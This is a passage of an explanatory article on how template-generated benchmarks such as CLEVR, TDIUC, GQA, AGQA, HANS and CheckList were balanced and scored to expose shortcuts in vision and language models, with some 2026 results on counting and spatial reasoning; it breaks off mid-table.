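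Half of the answers to existence questions are "yes" and half are "no", but a single question family can produce both "Are there any cubes?" and "Are there any large red metal cubes?" Johnson and colleagues suspect that the answer to the longer question is more likely to be "no", because fewer objects fit a more detailed description. If so, a model can do better than chance just by counting adjectives, even though the answers are balanced across the family.

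An early version of the generator's code, which the lead author posted as jcjohnson, contains a likely cause. To get enough "no" answers, the program makes up descriptions by randomly picking either a value or a blank for each attribute. A blank is one of nine options for colour and one of three or four for the other attributes, so these descriptions name about three attributes on average. The program takes its other descriptions from objects in the scene and uses every combination of their attributes, so these name only a little over two on average. Balancing the answers separately for each number of adjectives would have removed the cue.

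Counting questions are harder to balance. The possible answers run from 0 to 10, but a scene has at most ten objects and most questions ask about only some of them, so high counts are rare. A fully even spread would have required discarding nearly every question, so the generator only makes the spread more even. The posted code discards a question if its answer is over 1.1 times as common as the second most common answer, or over five times as common as the median one. These rules prevent any single answer from dominating, but several answers can still be much more common than the rest. Always giving the most common answer to counting questions scored 35%, compared with 9% if all eleven answers had been equally common.

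Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) found more problems remaining in the generator when they reused it for *CLOSURE*, a follow-up test. Counts of four or more are very unlikely in CLEVR. Because of how the code works, the answer is also never 0 when a counting question combines "or" with a spatial description. The check for degenerate questions covers only spatial relations, so some questions with "the same size as" may be easier than they look. This gap can't explain why the attention model did worse on shared attributes than on positions, since it would have made the shared-attribute questions easier.

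Interpreting the other results also requires the question-only score. The attention model's 52% on counting is only about ten points better than the LSTM's score without the image. On questions about whether two groups have equal numbers of objects, the attention model scored 60% and the LSTM 63%. The wording of these questions, too, provides clues to the answer, since a group with a longer description tends to be smaller.

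### Near-perfect scores, then new combinations

CLEVR's weaknesses didn't stay hard for long. In June 2017, six months after its release, a model called RN scored 95.5%, which was better than people. Suarez and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers had "effectively solved" CLEVR. Here are the accuracies they list, in per cent, with each type's approximate share of the questions from Johnson and colleagues. (The scores for the 2016 models differ by a few points from the original paper's.)

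| Question type | Share | Question only | Attention model, 2016 | People | RN, 2017 | FiLM, 2017 | DDRprog, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an attribute | 36 | 36.5 | 87.7 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Counting | 24 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 86.7 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Comparing attributes | 16 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Existence | 13 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
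| Comparing numbers | 8 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 98.4 |
| All questions | | 47.0 | 69.8 | 92.6 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 98.3 |

DDRprog learned from the functional programs during training, but RN and FiLM did not. Accuracy on questions that compare attributes had risen from chance to 97% or more. Still, all these models had trained on almost 700,000 questions from the same 90 families as the test questions, and 17,335 of the test questions also appear in the training set, though about other pictures. A score of 98% might mean that a model understands the language of CLEVR, or only that it has learned 90 question patterns very well.

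Bahdanau and colleagues designed CLOSURE to find out which. They noticed that in CLEVR, phrases like "the same size as the brown cube" never appear in questions that compare two objects, or next to "and" or "or". These phrases also never contain a spatial phrase such as "left of the sphere" or form part of one. They wrote seven new templates that use the phrases in these ways. In one of the new tests, a model has to count the things that are cubes or "cylinders that are the same size as the red object". The words, operations and kind of pictures were all familiar from training, but the words and operations were combined in new ways.

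For each test, they also measured accuracy on the most similar questions in CLEVR, which usually have a spatial phrase such as "left of" in place of a "matching phrase" such as "the same size as". The table gives the percentage accuracy on these familiar questions, then on the new ones.

| New combination | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, spatial phrase inside a matching phrase | 99 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
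| Existence, matching phrase inside a spatial phrase | 99 → 62 | 99 → 77 | 100 → 97 |
| Comparison with a matching phrase | 99 → 66 | 99 → 65 | 100 → 96 |
| Comparison with a matching and a spatial phrase | 98 → 66 | 99 → 66 | 100 → 95 |
| Counting with "or" and a matching phrase | 91 → 34 | 95 → 75 | 100 → 70 |
| Counting with "or", a matching and a spatial phrase | 75 → 35 | 92 → 70 | 100 → 50 |
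| Attribute query with "and", a matching and a spatial phrase | 96 → 41 | 99 → 64 | 100 → 33 |

FiLM's 34% and 35% on the counting questions are about what guessing would give, because Bahdanau and colleagues made 1, 2 and 3 the only answers and made them equally common. The comparison questions are yes/no, so 65% is closer to chance than to the familiar 99%.

The functional programs helped to locate the source of the errors. NS-VQA learns only to translate a question into a program, which ordinary code then runs, so its errors on the new questions must come from the translation. A neural module network instead trains one part per function and assembles these parts into a network for each question. Bahdanau and colleagues gave such a network the correct programs, which ruled out translation errors, but it still scored only 45% on counting with "or" and a matching phrase, compared with 94%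 on the familiar questions. Its parts had not learned to work in a new order, although researchers had invented the design to let them recombine parts freely. A redesigned version that passes less information between parts scored between 86% and 99% on all seven tests when given the correct programs.

The standard CLEVR score barely reflected these differences. Over repeated training runs, MAC's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on CLEVR but 25 points on the new "and" questions, so runs with nearly identical CLEVR scores had learned quite different things.

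A small amount of extra training removed much of the weakness. With 36 examples of each new template, and their programs, NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven tests. MAC improved on most but still got only 81% on comparisons with a matching phrase. For somebody who mainly wants a working system, the gap may be minor, since 252 examples closed it for NS-VQA. But a model that had understood "the same size as" would not have needed these examples, and they only help with combinations that somebody has thought of, while the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

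### Counting and spatial relations in 2026

Researchers now use generated scenes to test vision-language models, which are general-purpose language models that also accept pictures. For *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) made 100 scenes with CLEVR's drawing software and asked models where objects are relative to one another, both from the camera's position and from positions the models had to imagine. An object can be both to the right of another and behind it, so they scored answers with F1, which penalises both missing relations and wrong ones.

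With one scene at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94%, GPT-5.2 scored 80%, and Kimi K2.5 and two versions of Qwen 3.5 scored between 71% and 73%. On a small subset of the questions, three people scored 85% and the models averaged 80%. The models did best from the camera's position and lost 17 points on average when they had to imagine the view from another. Quarter turns were the hardest. A half turn only swaps left with right and front with behind, while a quarter turn changes left or right into front or behind.

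Gemini's score fell to 68% when the prompt contained twenty scenes with their questions. Prompt length was not the main reason, since on a smaller set of scenes, replacing the other nineteen with meaningless filler of the same length raised the score from 70% to 88%. Vellamcheti and colleagues also checked whether any arrangement of objects could make all of a model's answers about a scene true. Such an arrangement existed for 97 of 100 scenes when Gemini was given them one at a time, but for only 1 of 100 when it was given twenty together. CLEVR could not have detected such contradictions between answers, because it scores every question separately.

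Counting is still a weakness when there are many objects. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 200 pictures with 5 to 47 shapes each and asked how many belonged to a given class, such as parallelograms. Claude Opus 4.7 got 72.0% right. It got 96.5% right when asked to count all the shapes, and 95.9% when asked whether a single cut-out shape belonged to the class. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model was losing track of which shapes it had counted, and that most of its errors didn't come from missing or misreading single shapes.

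Those three figures don't settle whether Claude misreads shapes or loses track of them, because small errors add up. The pictures have 19 shapes on average. If a model judged each one independently with 95.9% accuracy, it would get all 19 right only 45% of the time, so misreading alone could produce more errors than Claude made. The true effect is probably smaller, since some shapes, such as circles and parallelograms, are easy to tell apart. A second experiment gives better evidence by printing a number above each shape, which makes it easier to keep track of but no easier to recognise. This raised Claude's accuracy by about 6 points, while GPT-5.4 mini and a Qwen model gained about 17. Losing track therefore explains some of the errors, though for Claude perhaps not most of them. Later work has set out formally when a test can trace a failure to one skill.

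Counting in generated pictures can also be easier than counting in photographs. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 58% to 80% of generated pictures with fewer than 60 dots, depending on the set-up. It scored 21% to 25% on photographs with 8 to 80 objects and 74% to 82% on photographs with 2 to 10. The number of objects seems to matter at least as much as whether the picture is a photograph.

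*Spatial-IQ* (2026) varied the number of objects in three-dimensional arrangements where some objects may be hidden behind others. With 4 to 8 objects, a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 counted correctly 31.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for people. With 26 or more, the models were correct 1.0% of the time and people 69.1%.

CLEVR would not have revealed this kind of weakness, because its scenes contain at most ten objects. In Chen and colleagues' simpler task of counting all the shapes, Claude Opus 4.7 counted correctly in all 38 pictures with up to ten shapes, 18 of 22 with 31 to 40, and 1 of 3 with more than 40.

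## 2017 to 2021: balancing the questions or balancing the score

CLEVR's designers could make the answers roughly even because they also made the scenes. This is harder with real photographs and videos, where most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Their labels also produce far more questions of some types than of others. Some researchers discarded questions until the common types and answers no longer dominated, while others kept the questions and changed how they averaged the scores.

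### Twelve question types, five averages

Kafle and Kanan changed how scores were averaged. Their 2017 dataset, TDIUC (Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge), has 1,654,167 questions of 12 types about 167,437 photographs. A program generated 78% of the questions by filling templates from existing labels. Nearly all the others came from two older datasets. Volunteers wrote the remaining 937, because templates couldn't easily produce questions about people's feelings or about what an object is for.

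Some question types have far more questions than others. Questions about whether an object is present ("Is there a cat in the image?") and absurd questions, which ask about something that isn't in the photograph, together make up 62% of the dataset. There are only 521 utility questions, such as "What object can be used to break glass?", so a model that got all of them wrong would lose just 0.03 points of simple accuracy.

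Mean-per-type accuracy, which counts every type equally, comes in two versions. With $T$ types and an accuracy of $a_t$ on type $t$, they are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t \qquad\qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{T}{\sum_t 1/a_t}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest scores. A model that scores 90% on one question type and 10% on another has an arithmetic mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

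A model can still do well on a question type by always guessing that type's most common answer. Kafle and Kanan therefore also report normalized scores, which average the accuracies for each correct answer within a type. On counting questions, where the most common answer is "two", a model that always gives that answer scores 36.2%. Its normalized score is 6.25%, because it has 100% accuracy when the correct answer is "two" and 0% for the other 15 possible answers.

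Here are the results of four systems, in per cent. MLP is a plain four-layer network that receives features of the question and the photograph side by side. MCB combines every question feature with every photograph feature, and a version with an attention mechanism won the 2016 VQA challenge. RAU processes the question and the photograph in several passes.

| Measure | MLP | MCB | MCB with attention | RAU |
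|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple accuracy | 81.07 | 79.20 | 81.86 | 84.26 |
| Arithmetic mean per type | 60.87 | 65.75 | 67.90 | 67.81 |
| Harmonic mean per type | 42.80 | 58.03 | 60.47 | 59.00 |
| Arithmetic mean, normalized | 31.36 | 39.81 | 42.24 | 41.04 |
| Harmonic mean, normalized | 9.46 | 24.77 | 27.28 | 23.99 |

MLP beats MCB on simple accuracy and loses on everything else. (Rankings of language models later turned out to depend on the mixture of questions too.) To see where the reversal comes from, one can multiply MLP's lead on each type by the type's weight. The last two columns do this, in points, assuming that the test questions have the same mixture as the whole dataset:

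| Question type | Questions | MLP | MCB | MLP's lead in simple accuracy | MLP's lead in arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 657,134 | 92.3 | 91.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Absurd | 366,654 | 96.0 | 83.4 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| Colour | 195,564 | 53.6 | 56.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Counting | 164,762 | 51.1 | 50.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Kind of object | 93,555 | 80.6 | 84.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Scene | 66,706 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
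| Position | 38,326 | 21.9 | 33.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Sport | 31,644 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Other attributes | 28,676 | 41.8 | 53.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Activity | 8,530 | 39.2 | 51.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Sentiment | 2,095 | 58.3 | 65.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Utility | 521 | 13.5 | 33.9 | 0.0 | −1.7 |

MLP leads MCB by 1.9 points in simple accuracy, but it is ahead on only three question types. Absurd questions alone contribute 2.8 points, more than the whole lead. MCB is more than 10 points better on position, activity, utility and other attributes, but those four types make up less than 5% of the questions.

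Equal weights make the result depend heavily on very few questions. All the published utility scores are multiples of 1/171, so the test set apparently had 171 utility questions, against almost 200,000 about object presence. MCB's 33.9% on utility therefore has a standard error of 3.6 points. Yet utility counts for a twelfth of the arithmetic mean and accounts for 1.7 points of MCB's 4.9-point lead. The harmonic mean depends on it even more, because utility is MLP's worst type. Without utility questions, MCB's lead on that measure would shrink from 15 points to about 9. MCB would still be clearly ahead on both means, so luck on these few questions doesn't explain the reversal.

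RAU leads MCB with attention by 2.4 points in simple accuracy. With about half a million test questions, that lead is too large to be noise, but it comes entirely from the absurd questions. On the arithmetic mean, MCB with attention is ahead by 0.09 points, and two more correct answers from RAU on utility questions would have erased that lead.

Normalizing by answer splits already small sets of questions into even smaller groups. A model that always answers "yes" gets a normalized score of 1.22%, or 1/82, on the 171 utility questions, so these seem to have had 82 different answers, with about two questions for each.

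The means also depend on how the designer divides questions into types. TDIUC treats sports and other activities as separate types, so recognising what people are doing counts for two twelfths of the mean. If Kafle and Kanan had merged the two types, it would have counted for one eleventh.

### Rare answers, absurd questions and "no"

The normalized scores were often far below the ordinary ones. MCB with attention scored 93.1% on recognising scenes, but 38.5% after normalization, because five answers cover over 80% of the questions in that type. To test whether rare answers are harder or the models had just learned to prefer common ones, Kafle and Kanan trained MCB (without attention) on only the questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times in the dataset. On test questions with similarly rare answers, it scored 50.1%, compared with 38.6% after training on everything. On colour questions,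 its accuracy rose from 6.8% to 84.3%.

They conclude that MCB can learn rare answers but favours common ones. The comparison overstates this, because a model that has never encountered the answer "white" can't wrongly give it and has only a few rare colours to choose from. Still, MCB's 84% accuracy means it could tell those rare colours apart, so poor vision doesn't explain the 6.8%.

The absurd questions were supposed to force models to use the photograph. For each photograph, a program listed objects that were absent and picked three questions about them from elsewhere in TDIUC. The correct answer is always "does not apply". The same question can be absurd for one photograph and genuine for another, so it should be impossible to tell which it is from the question alone.

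A question-only model got 96.71% of the absurd questions right, but only 6.77% of the same questions when they were genuine. It had learned which questions are usually absurd and nearly always answered "does not apply" to them. MCB got 62.4% of the genuine versions right, and 68.8% with attention, so it was more useful despite its lower score on the absurd ones.

A score on absurd questions means little without the score on their genuine counterparts. MLP leads MCB in simple accuracy because it scores 96.0% on absurd questions, but a model that sees no photographs scores slightly higher on them. Mean-per-type accuracy reduces these questions' share of the score from 22% to a twelfth, but no choice of weights can remove the shortcut of answering them without looking at the image.

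The shortcut also lowered accuracy on other questions. A simple linear classifier scored 24% on recognising activities when trained with the absurd questions, and 49% when Kafle and Kanan left them out. It had apparently been labelling genuine questions as absurd. The same change raised MCB's score only from 51% to 54%.

Later designers have kept unanswerable questions. Akter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *VISREAS*, generated some by changing a detail, so that an apple to the left of a knife becomes an apple to the right of it. The two versions sound equally plausible, which should give a question-only model fewer clues. They also avoided TDIUC's problem of question types with too few questions. About 64% of their training questions are about colour, but the validation set has between 900 and 1,500 questions for each of its 14 attributes, enough to keep the standard error for each below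 2 points.

For object presence, Kafle and Kanan did balance the questions, so that exactly half have the answer "yes". After training on older datasets, MCB with attention got 86.3% of the "yes" questions and 11.2% of the "no" questions right. Training on TDIUC raised these scores to 95.0% and 92.3%, which supports Kafle and Kanan's view that skewed training data caused MCB's trouble with such questions.

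That is a strong argument for balancing, but Kafle and Kanan didn't want to balance every question type. They thought doing so would be difficult and would distort real-world frequencies, so they recommended correcting the score instead.

### Thinning out the common answers

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) introduces a dataset of the same name that applies CLEVR's approach to photographs. Software combined human-written scene graphs for 113,018 pictures with 524 question patterns to produce 22.7 million questions, each with a functional program.

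Hudson and Manning used the functional programs to group the questions precisely. A global group contains all questions with the same kind of answer, such as colours. Questions in a local group also share a subject, so questions about the colour of apples form one group and questions about the material of tables form another. Hudson and Manning smoothed the distribution of answers in the global groups first and then in the local ones.

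Within a group, the smoothing program sorts the answers from most to least common. It treats the most common answer as the "head" and the others as the "tail", then discards random questions from the head until the head is no more than a fixed number of times as large as the tail. It then moves the second answer into the head and repeats the check, continuing down the list. Limits on the ratio between neighbouring answers preserve their order of frequency.

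Suppose a group has 1,000 questions about the colour of apples, of which 800 have the answer "red", 150 "green" and 50 "yellow". The head may be at most three times as large as the tail, and each answer must stay at least 1.2 times as common as the next.

1. The head is "red" (800) and the tail is "green" and "yellow" (200). The head may have at most 600 questions, so the program discards 200 of the red ones.
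2. The head is now "red" and "green" (750) and the tail is "yellow" (50). The head may have at most 150. Cutting both answers to a fifth would leave 120 red and 30 green questions, but then green would be rarer than yellow. The program therefore stops at 60 green questions and cuts the red ones to 90.

The group ends up with 90 red, 60 green and 50 yellow questions. Always answering "red" used to score 80% and now scores 45%. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are, rises 74%, from 0.88 to 1.54 bits. Hudson and Manning report a 72% rise for GQA as a whole.

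Balancing also discards many questions, 800 of the 1,000 in the example. GQA shrank from 22.7 million questions to 1.7 million, but part of that reduction came from a separate step in which Hudson and Manning removed near-duplicates and surplus questions of the more common types.

How well did it work? Always giving the most common answer in each local group scored 31.3% on the smoothed test. A question-only LSTM scored 41.1%, the best model with the photograph, MAC, scored 54.1%, and people scored 89.3%. The gap between the LSTM and MAC varied a lot between types:

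| Question type | Most common answer in local group | Question only | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object ("Is there an apple in the picture?") | 54.0 | 74.3 | 81.5 | 88.1 |
| Attribute ("What color is the apple?") | 42.7 | 48.3 | 59.8 | 90.7 |
| Relation ("What is the small girl wearing?") | 20.2 | 33.2 | 46.2 | 89.2 |
| Category ("What kind of fruit is on the table?") | 17.3 | 22.3 | 44.4 | 90.3 |
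| Global ("How is the weather in the image?") | 20.2 | 27.2 | 60.8 | 92.3 |

On the object questions, the LSTM scored 20 points higher than always giving the most common answer would, and only 7 points lower than MAC. The smoothing had made "yes" and "no" nearly even within each group, but the LSTM could evidently still guess many answers from the rest of the wording. A score of 81% on this type is therefore weak evidence that a model can find objects, while 61% on the global questions is much better evidence that it uses the photograph.

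Hudson and Manning also used the functional programs to check for contradictions, which are harder to avoid by guessing. When a model answered a question correctly, they tested it on other questions whose answers follow from that answer. A model that has said an apple is red, for example, shouldn't then say it is green. MAC got 81.6% of these follow-up questions right, the LSTM 68.7% and people 98.4%.

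### From 192 million questions to 3.9 million

Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2021), in *AGQA*, applied the method to 9,600 videos of people doing things at home. Their 28 templates produced 192 million questions, such as "What did the person hold after putting a phone somewhere?" They smoothed the distribution of answers much as Hudson and Manning had. For questions with two possible answers, they made both equally common. For open questions, they aimed to have the most common fifth of the answers cover no more than 30% of the questions.

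Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also balanced the phrases that refer to a time. "What did they put down last before washing a dish?" often has the same answer as "What did they put down last?", and a model can then ignore the time phrase and still answer correctly. Questions like this were much more common than those in which the phrase changes the answer, so the researchers discarded questions until the two kinds were about equally frequent.

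They then changed the balance of question structures. Yes/no templates generate a very large number of questions, because a program can ask about every possible object and action, while open questions are limited to what happens in the video. The targets were at least 50% open questions, about 15% each for comparing, choosing and verifying, and 5% for logic. The table shows the accuracies of HCRN, one of the best video models of the time.

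| Structure | Generated (millions) | Kept (millions) | Share before | Share after | HCRN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify ("Did they lie on a bed?") | 131.0 | 0.59 | 68% | 15% | 71.1% |
| Logic ("Were they holding a dish but not a blanket?") | 52.0 | 0.19 | 27% | 5% | 69.9% |
| Choose ("Did they open a closet or a refrigerator?") | 6.1 | 0.59 | 3% | 15% | 40.6% |
| Open ("What did they hold?") | 2.2 | 1.98 | 1% | 51% | 37.2% |
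| Compare ("Were they running or sitting for longer?") | 1.5 | 0.57 | 1% | 15% | 58.8% |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept 90% of the open questions and less than 0.5% of the verifying ones. HCRN scored 47.4% on the resulting set. Weighted by the original mixture, the same five accuracies would have averaged about 69%. The 22-point difference comes only from which questions the designers kept. Neither score is the "true" one, because the original mixture reflects how many sentences the templates could produce and the new one reflects what the designers wanted to emphasise.

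The balanced set still contained a serious shortcut. A version of HCRN that never received the videos scored 47.0%, only 0.4 points less than the version that did. On questions about whether something exists or happens, exactly half the answers were "yes", but the version without videos got 72.1% right.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2022), in *AGQA 2.0*, traced this to groups that were too broad. They had balanced all questions about holding a dish as one group. But someone about to open a refrigerator is probably in a kitchen, and so more likely to be holding a dish. The answer to "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" could be "yes" most of the time, as long as questions about holding a dish at other moments had enough "no" answers to offset it. The new version balances each combination of object, action and time separately.

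With the finer groups, the score without videos on existence questions fell from 72.1% to 50.1%, and HCRN's score with videos fell from 72.2% to 50.0%. HCRN apparently had no ability to answer these questions, though its earlier score had looked respectable.

The finer balancing left 2.27 million of 96.85 million questions and may also have changed the ranking. A model called HME led on the first version with 47.7%, but on the second it came last of three with 39.9%, while HCRN led with 42.1%. Other changes in the second version, such as the removal of ambiguous references, may also have contributed.

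### The case for keeping the common answers

Apples are red more often than yellow, so "red" is a sensible guess when a model can barely make out an apple in a dark corner of a photograph. A test with equal numbers of every colour would penalise that guess. Hudson and Manning call an educated guess "a legitimate choice" when there is no other information, which is why their smoothing keeps the answers in order of frequency.

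VQA-CP, a 2018 rearrangement of the VQA data, changes the usual answers to questions with a given opening between the training and test sets, so a model that relies on the training frequencies does badly. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed specifically to score well on its unusual test set, which defeated the purpose of having one.

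*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues more generally that balancing single words still leaves combinations of words that a model can exploit. For example, a model that labels text as positive or negative might be trained on "very good" and "not bad" as positive examples and "very bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. But the model can still memorise the pairs. If it learns that "very good" is always positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

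To prevent this, a designer could balance the pairs too, as AGQA 2.0 did with combinations of object, action and time. But then "very good" would have to be negative as often as positive, and a model could no longer learn from the data what the phrase means. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that if a designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing is left to learn. They doubt that any lesser degree of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the useful information. They also argue that models need default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift, because most texts leave such things out.

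This argument is much stronger for training data than for tests, because a test doesn't have to teach anything. In AGQA 2.0, the video still contains the answer to a perfectly balanced yes/no question, and a question-only score of 50% is what the designers wanted. But the argument about default assumptions does apply to tests. A model that uses such assumptions well will be more useful on ordinary photographs than its score on a balanced test suggests.

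Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, proposed keeping the uneven answers and reporting separate scores for common and rare ones. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, takes its questions from the smoothed version of GQA, where many local groups remain uneven. They measure unevenness by dividing the entropy of a group's answers by the maximum possible for that number of answers, and keep groups below 0.9. The imaginary apple group would have qualified before smoothing, at 0.56, but not afterwards, at 0.97.

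An answer is in the tail if its number of questions is at most 1.2 times the group's average per answer, and in the head otherwise. In the original apple group, the average is 333 questions, so the limit is 400. "Red" is in the head and the other two colours are in the tail. Whether an answer is rare depends on the group, since red is common for roses but rare for violets.

Kervadec and colleagues checked that the tail score detects a bias they had introduced themselves. They trained one network on GQA's smoothed questions and another on equally large samples of the unsmoothed ones. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 60.7% for the first network and 59.8% for the second. The gap was wider on tail answers (45.4% and 41.9%) and widest on the rarest answers (24.6% and 18.3%). In relative terms, training on the unsmoothed questions lowered accuracy by 1.4% overall and by 25.7% on the rarest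 answers.

A lower score on rare answers could also mean that those questions are harder. To check, Kervadec and colleagues trained a model that receives a correct list of the objects instead of the photograph. Its accuracy was nearly the same for rare and common answers, so the questions with rare answers don't require harder reasoning. Models that worked from photographs often gave common answers to these questions. LXMERT, the best of them, gave a head answer to 25% of the tail questions, and to 42% when the tail included only the rarest answers. Some of these may have been sensible guesses about objects that were difficult to see, and the tail score can't separate such guesses from answers that ignored the photograph.

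GQA-OOD also helped expose methods that had been adapted to VQA-CP, a test that artificially reverses answer frequencies. One such method, LM, is meant to stop a model from relying on typical answers. It raised a standard model's score on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%, but on GQA-OOD it lowered the same model's score on rare answers (the tail) from 42.1% to 32.2% and on common answers (the head) from 49.1% to 35.9%.

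Splitting the score leaves few questions for the rare answers. The part of GQA-OOD on which Kervadec and colleagues compare models has 1,733 questions with common answers (the head) and 1,063 with rare ones (the tail). They note that the model MMN equals LXMERT on GQA, at 59.6%, but has more trouble with rare answers, scoring 48.0% to LXMERT's 49.8%. Each tail score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a difference of 1.8 could easily be chance. MMN also scored 2.2 points lower than LXMERT on the head, so there is little evidence that it is particularly weak on rare answers.

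GQA-OOD's frequencies aren't really natural either, because they depend on which objects people labelled, which patterns the generator used and how far Hudson and Manning smoothed the results. So neither the overall score nor the head score indicates how often a model will fail in use. But the tail score is better than a smoothed test with a single total at showing whether a model fails when the usual answer is wrong.

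All of these models had trained on questions from the same generator as the test, so they could learn its answer frequencies. Today's general-purpose models usually take such tests without that training, and smoothing then seems to matter less. *ReasonVQA* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) applied GQA's smoothing to template questions that combine photographs with facts from an online knowledge base, such as who designed a skyscraper. It tested 13 models, without training them first, on about 78,000 questions before smoothing and 52,000 after. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8% on open questions and from 76.6% to 73.4% on multiple choice. On open questions, the accuracy of most other models changed by about a point or less, and two or three improved slightly.

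## 2018 to 2022: templates that test one hypothesis about a language model

Balanced answers make guessing less rewarding, but they don't reveal how a model reaches its answers. From 2018 onwards, several groups of researchers hypothesized that models relied on a particular shortcut or bias, then wrote templates on which it would give wrong answers. Many of these were contrast templates, which produce instances that differ in only one feature, so that a difference in a model's answers can be traced to that feature. The pairs of photographs in VQA 2.0 had a similar purpose, but a program that writes both sentences can control the differences much more tightly.

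### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or just by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) separates these explanations by changing the first sentence to "The actor was paid by the judge," which has the same words but does not imply the second sentence.

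The training data gave good reason to suspect a shortcut. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, complete word overlap goes with the answer "yes" in 2,158 pairs and with "no" in only 261. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, such as answering "no" whenever it sees "not".

Their test set, HANS, covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. One is to accept as implied any unbroken stretch of the first sentence, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced." The other is to accept any complete clause, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran." For each of the three shortcuts, HANS has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails. Each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns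 and verbs that go together plausibly, so a model can't reject a sentence just because it is absurd.

BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI. Here are its accuracies on some of the HANS templates, in per cent:

| Contrast, with example words | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Adverb: "certainly" or "probably" | 100 | 8 |
| Condition: "because" or "unless" | 100 | 50 |
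| Verb: "remembered that" or "said that" | 99 | 22 |
| Link between clauses: "and" or "or" | 100 | 1 |
| Passive: roles kept or reversed | 100 | 0 |

Across all thirty templates, BERT averaged 98% when the answer was "yes" and 12% when it was "no". This split shows that it answered "yes" almost every time, whereas its overall score of 55% alone would have looked like guessing.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers scored 76% on HANS, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate whichever answer was correct (75% and 77%), so they were evidently not using the shortcut.

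McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on examples that only swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor." When they added 30,000 examples from the HANS templates to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score stayed about the same.

BERT might just have memorised the templates, so the researchers also left some out of training. BERT still did well on the adverb templates it had not seen. But when the training data contained passives with the answer "no" and none with "yes", it got every "yes" passive wrong. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to answer "no" to passives. Training data, like test data, needs examples of both sides of a contrast.

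### CheckList's grid of abilities and tests

HANS requires a hypothesis about one shortcut. CheckList, the method for which Ribeiro and colleagues wrote their negation template, helps developers come up with many hypotheses. It is a grid whose rows are abilities, such as negation, vocabulary, handling names and understanding the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test has simple instances with known answers. The negation template is one.
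- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs from the same model, so they work on unlabelled real text. Google's sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. But a model that calls every tweet neutral would pass every invariance test, so these tests can't replace questions with known answers.

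The simple templates also exposed failures that an ordinary test set did not. BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of film reviews containing a negation, but only 26.0% and 69.8% of template sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The models probably did better on full reviews because other words in them indicate the sentiment.

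The words that fill a template's slots can matter as much as the template. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. Much of the problem was gender bias, but a single failure rate would have made it look like an inability to handle negation.

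To find out whether CheckList helps, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They had two hours, including instructions. A third of them got no guidance, a third got the list of abilities, and a third got the list and the tools for filling templates. The averages per person were:

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and template tools |
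|---|---|---|---|
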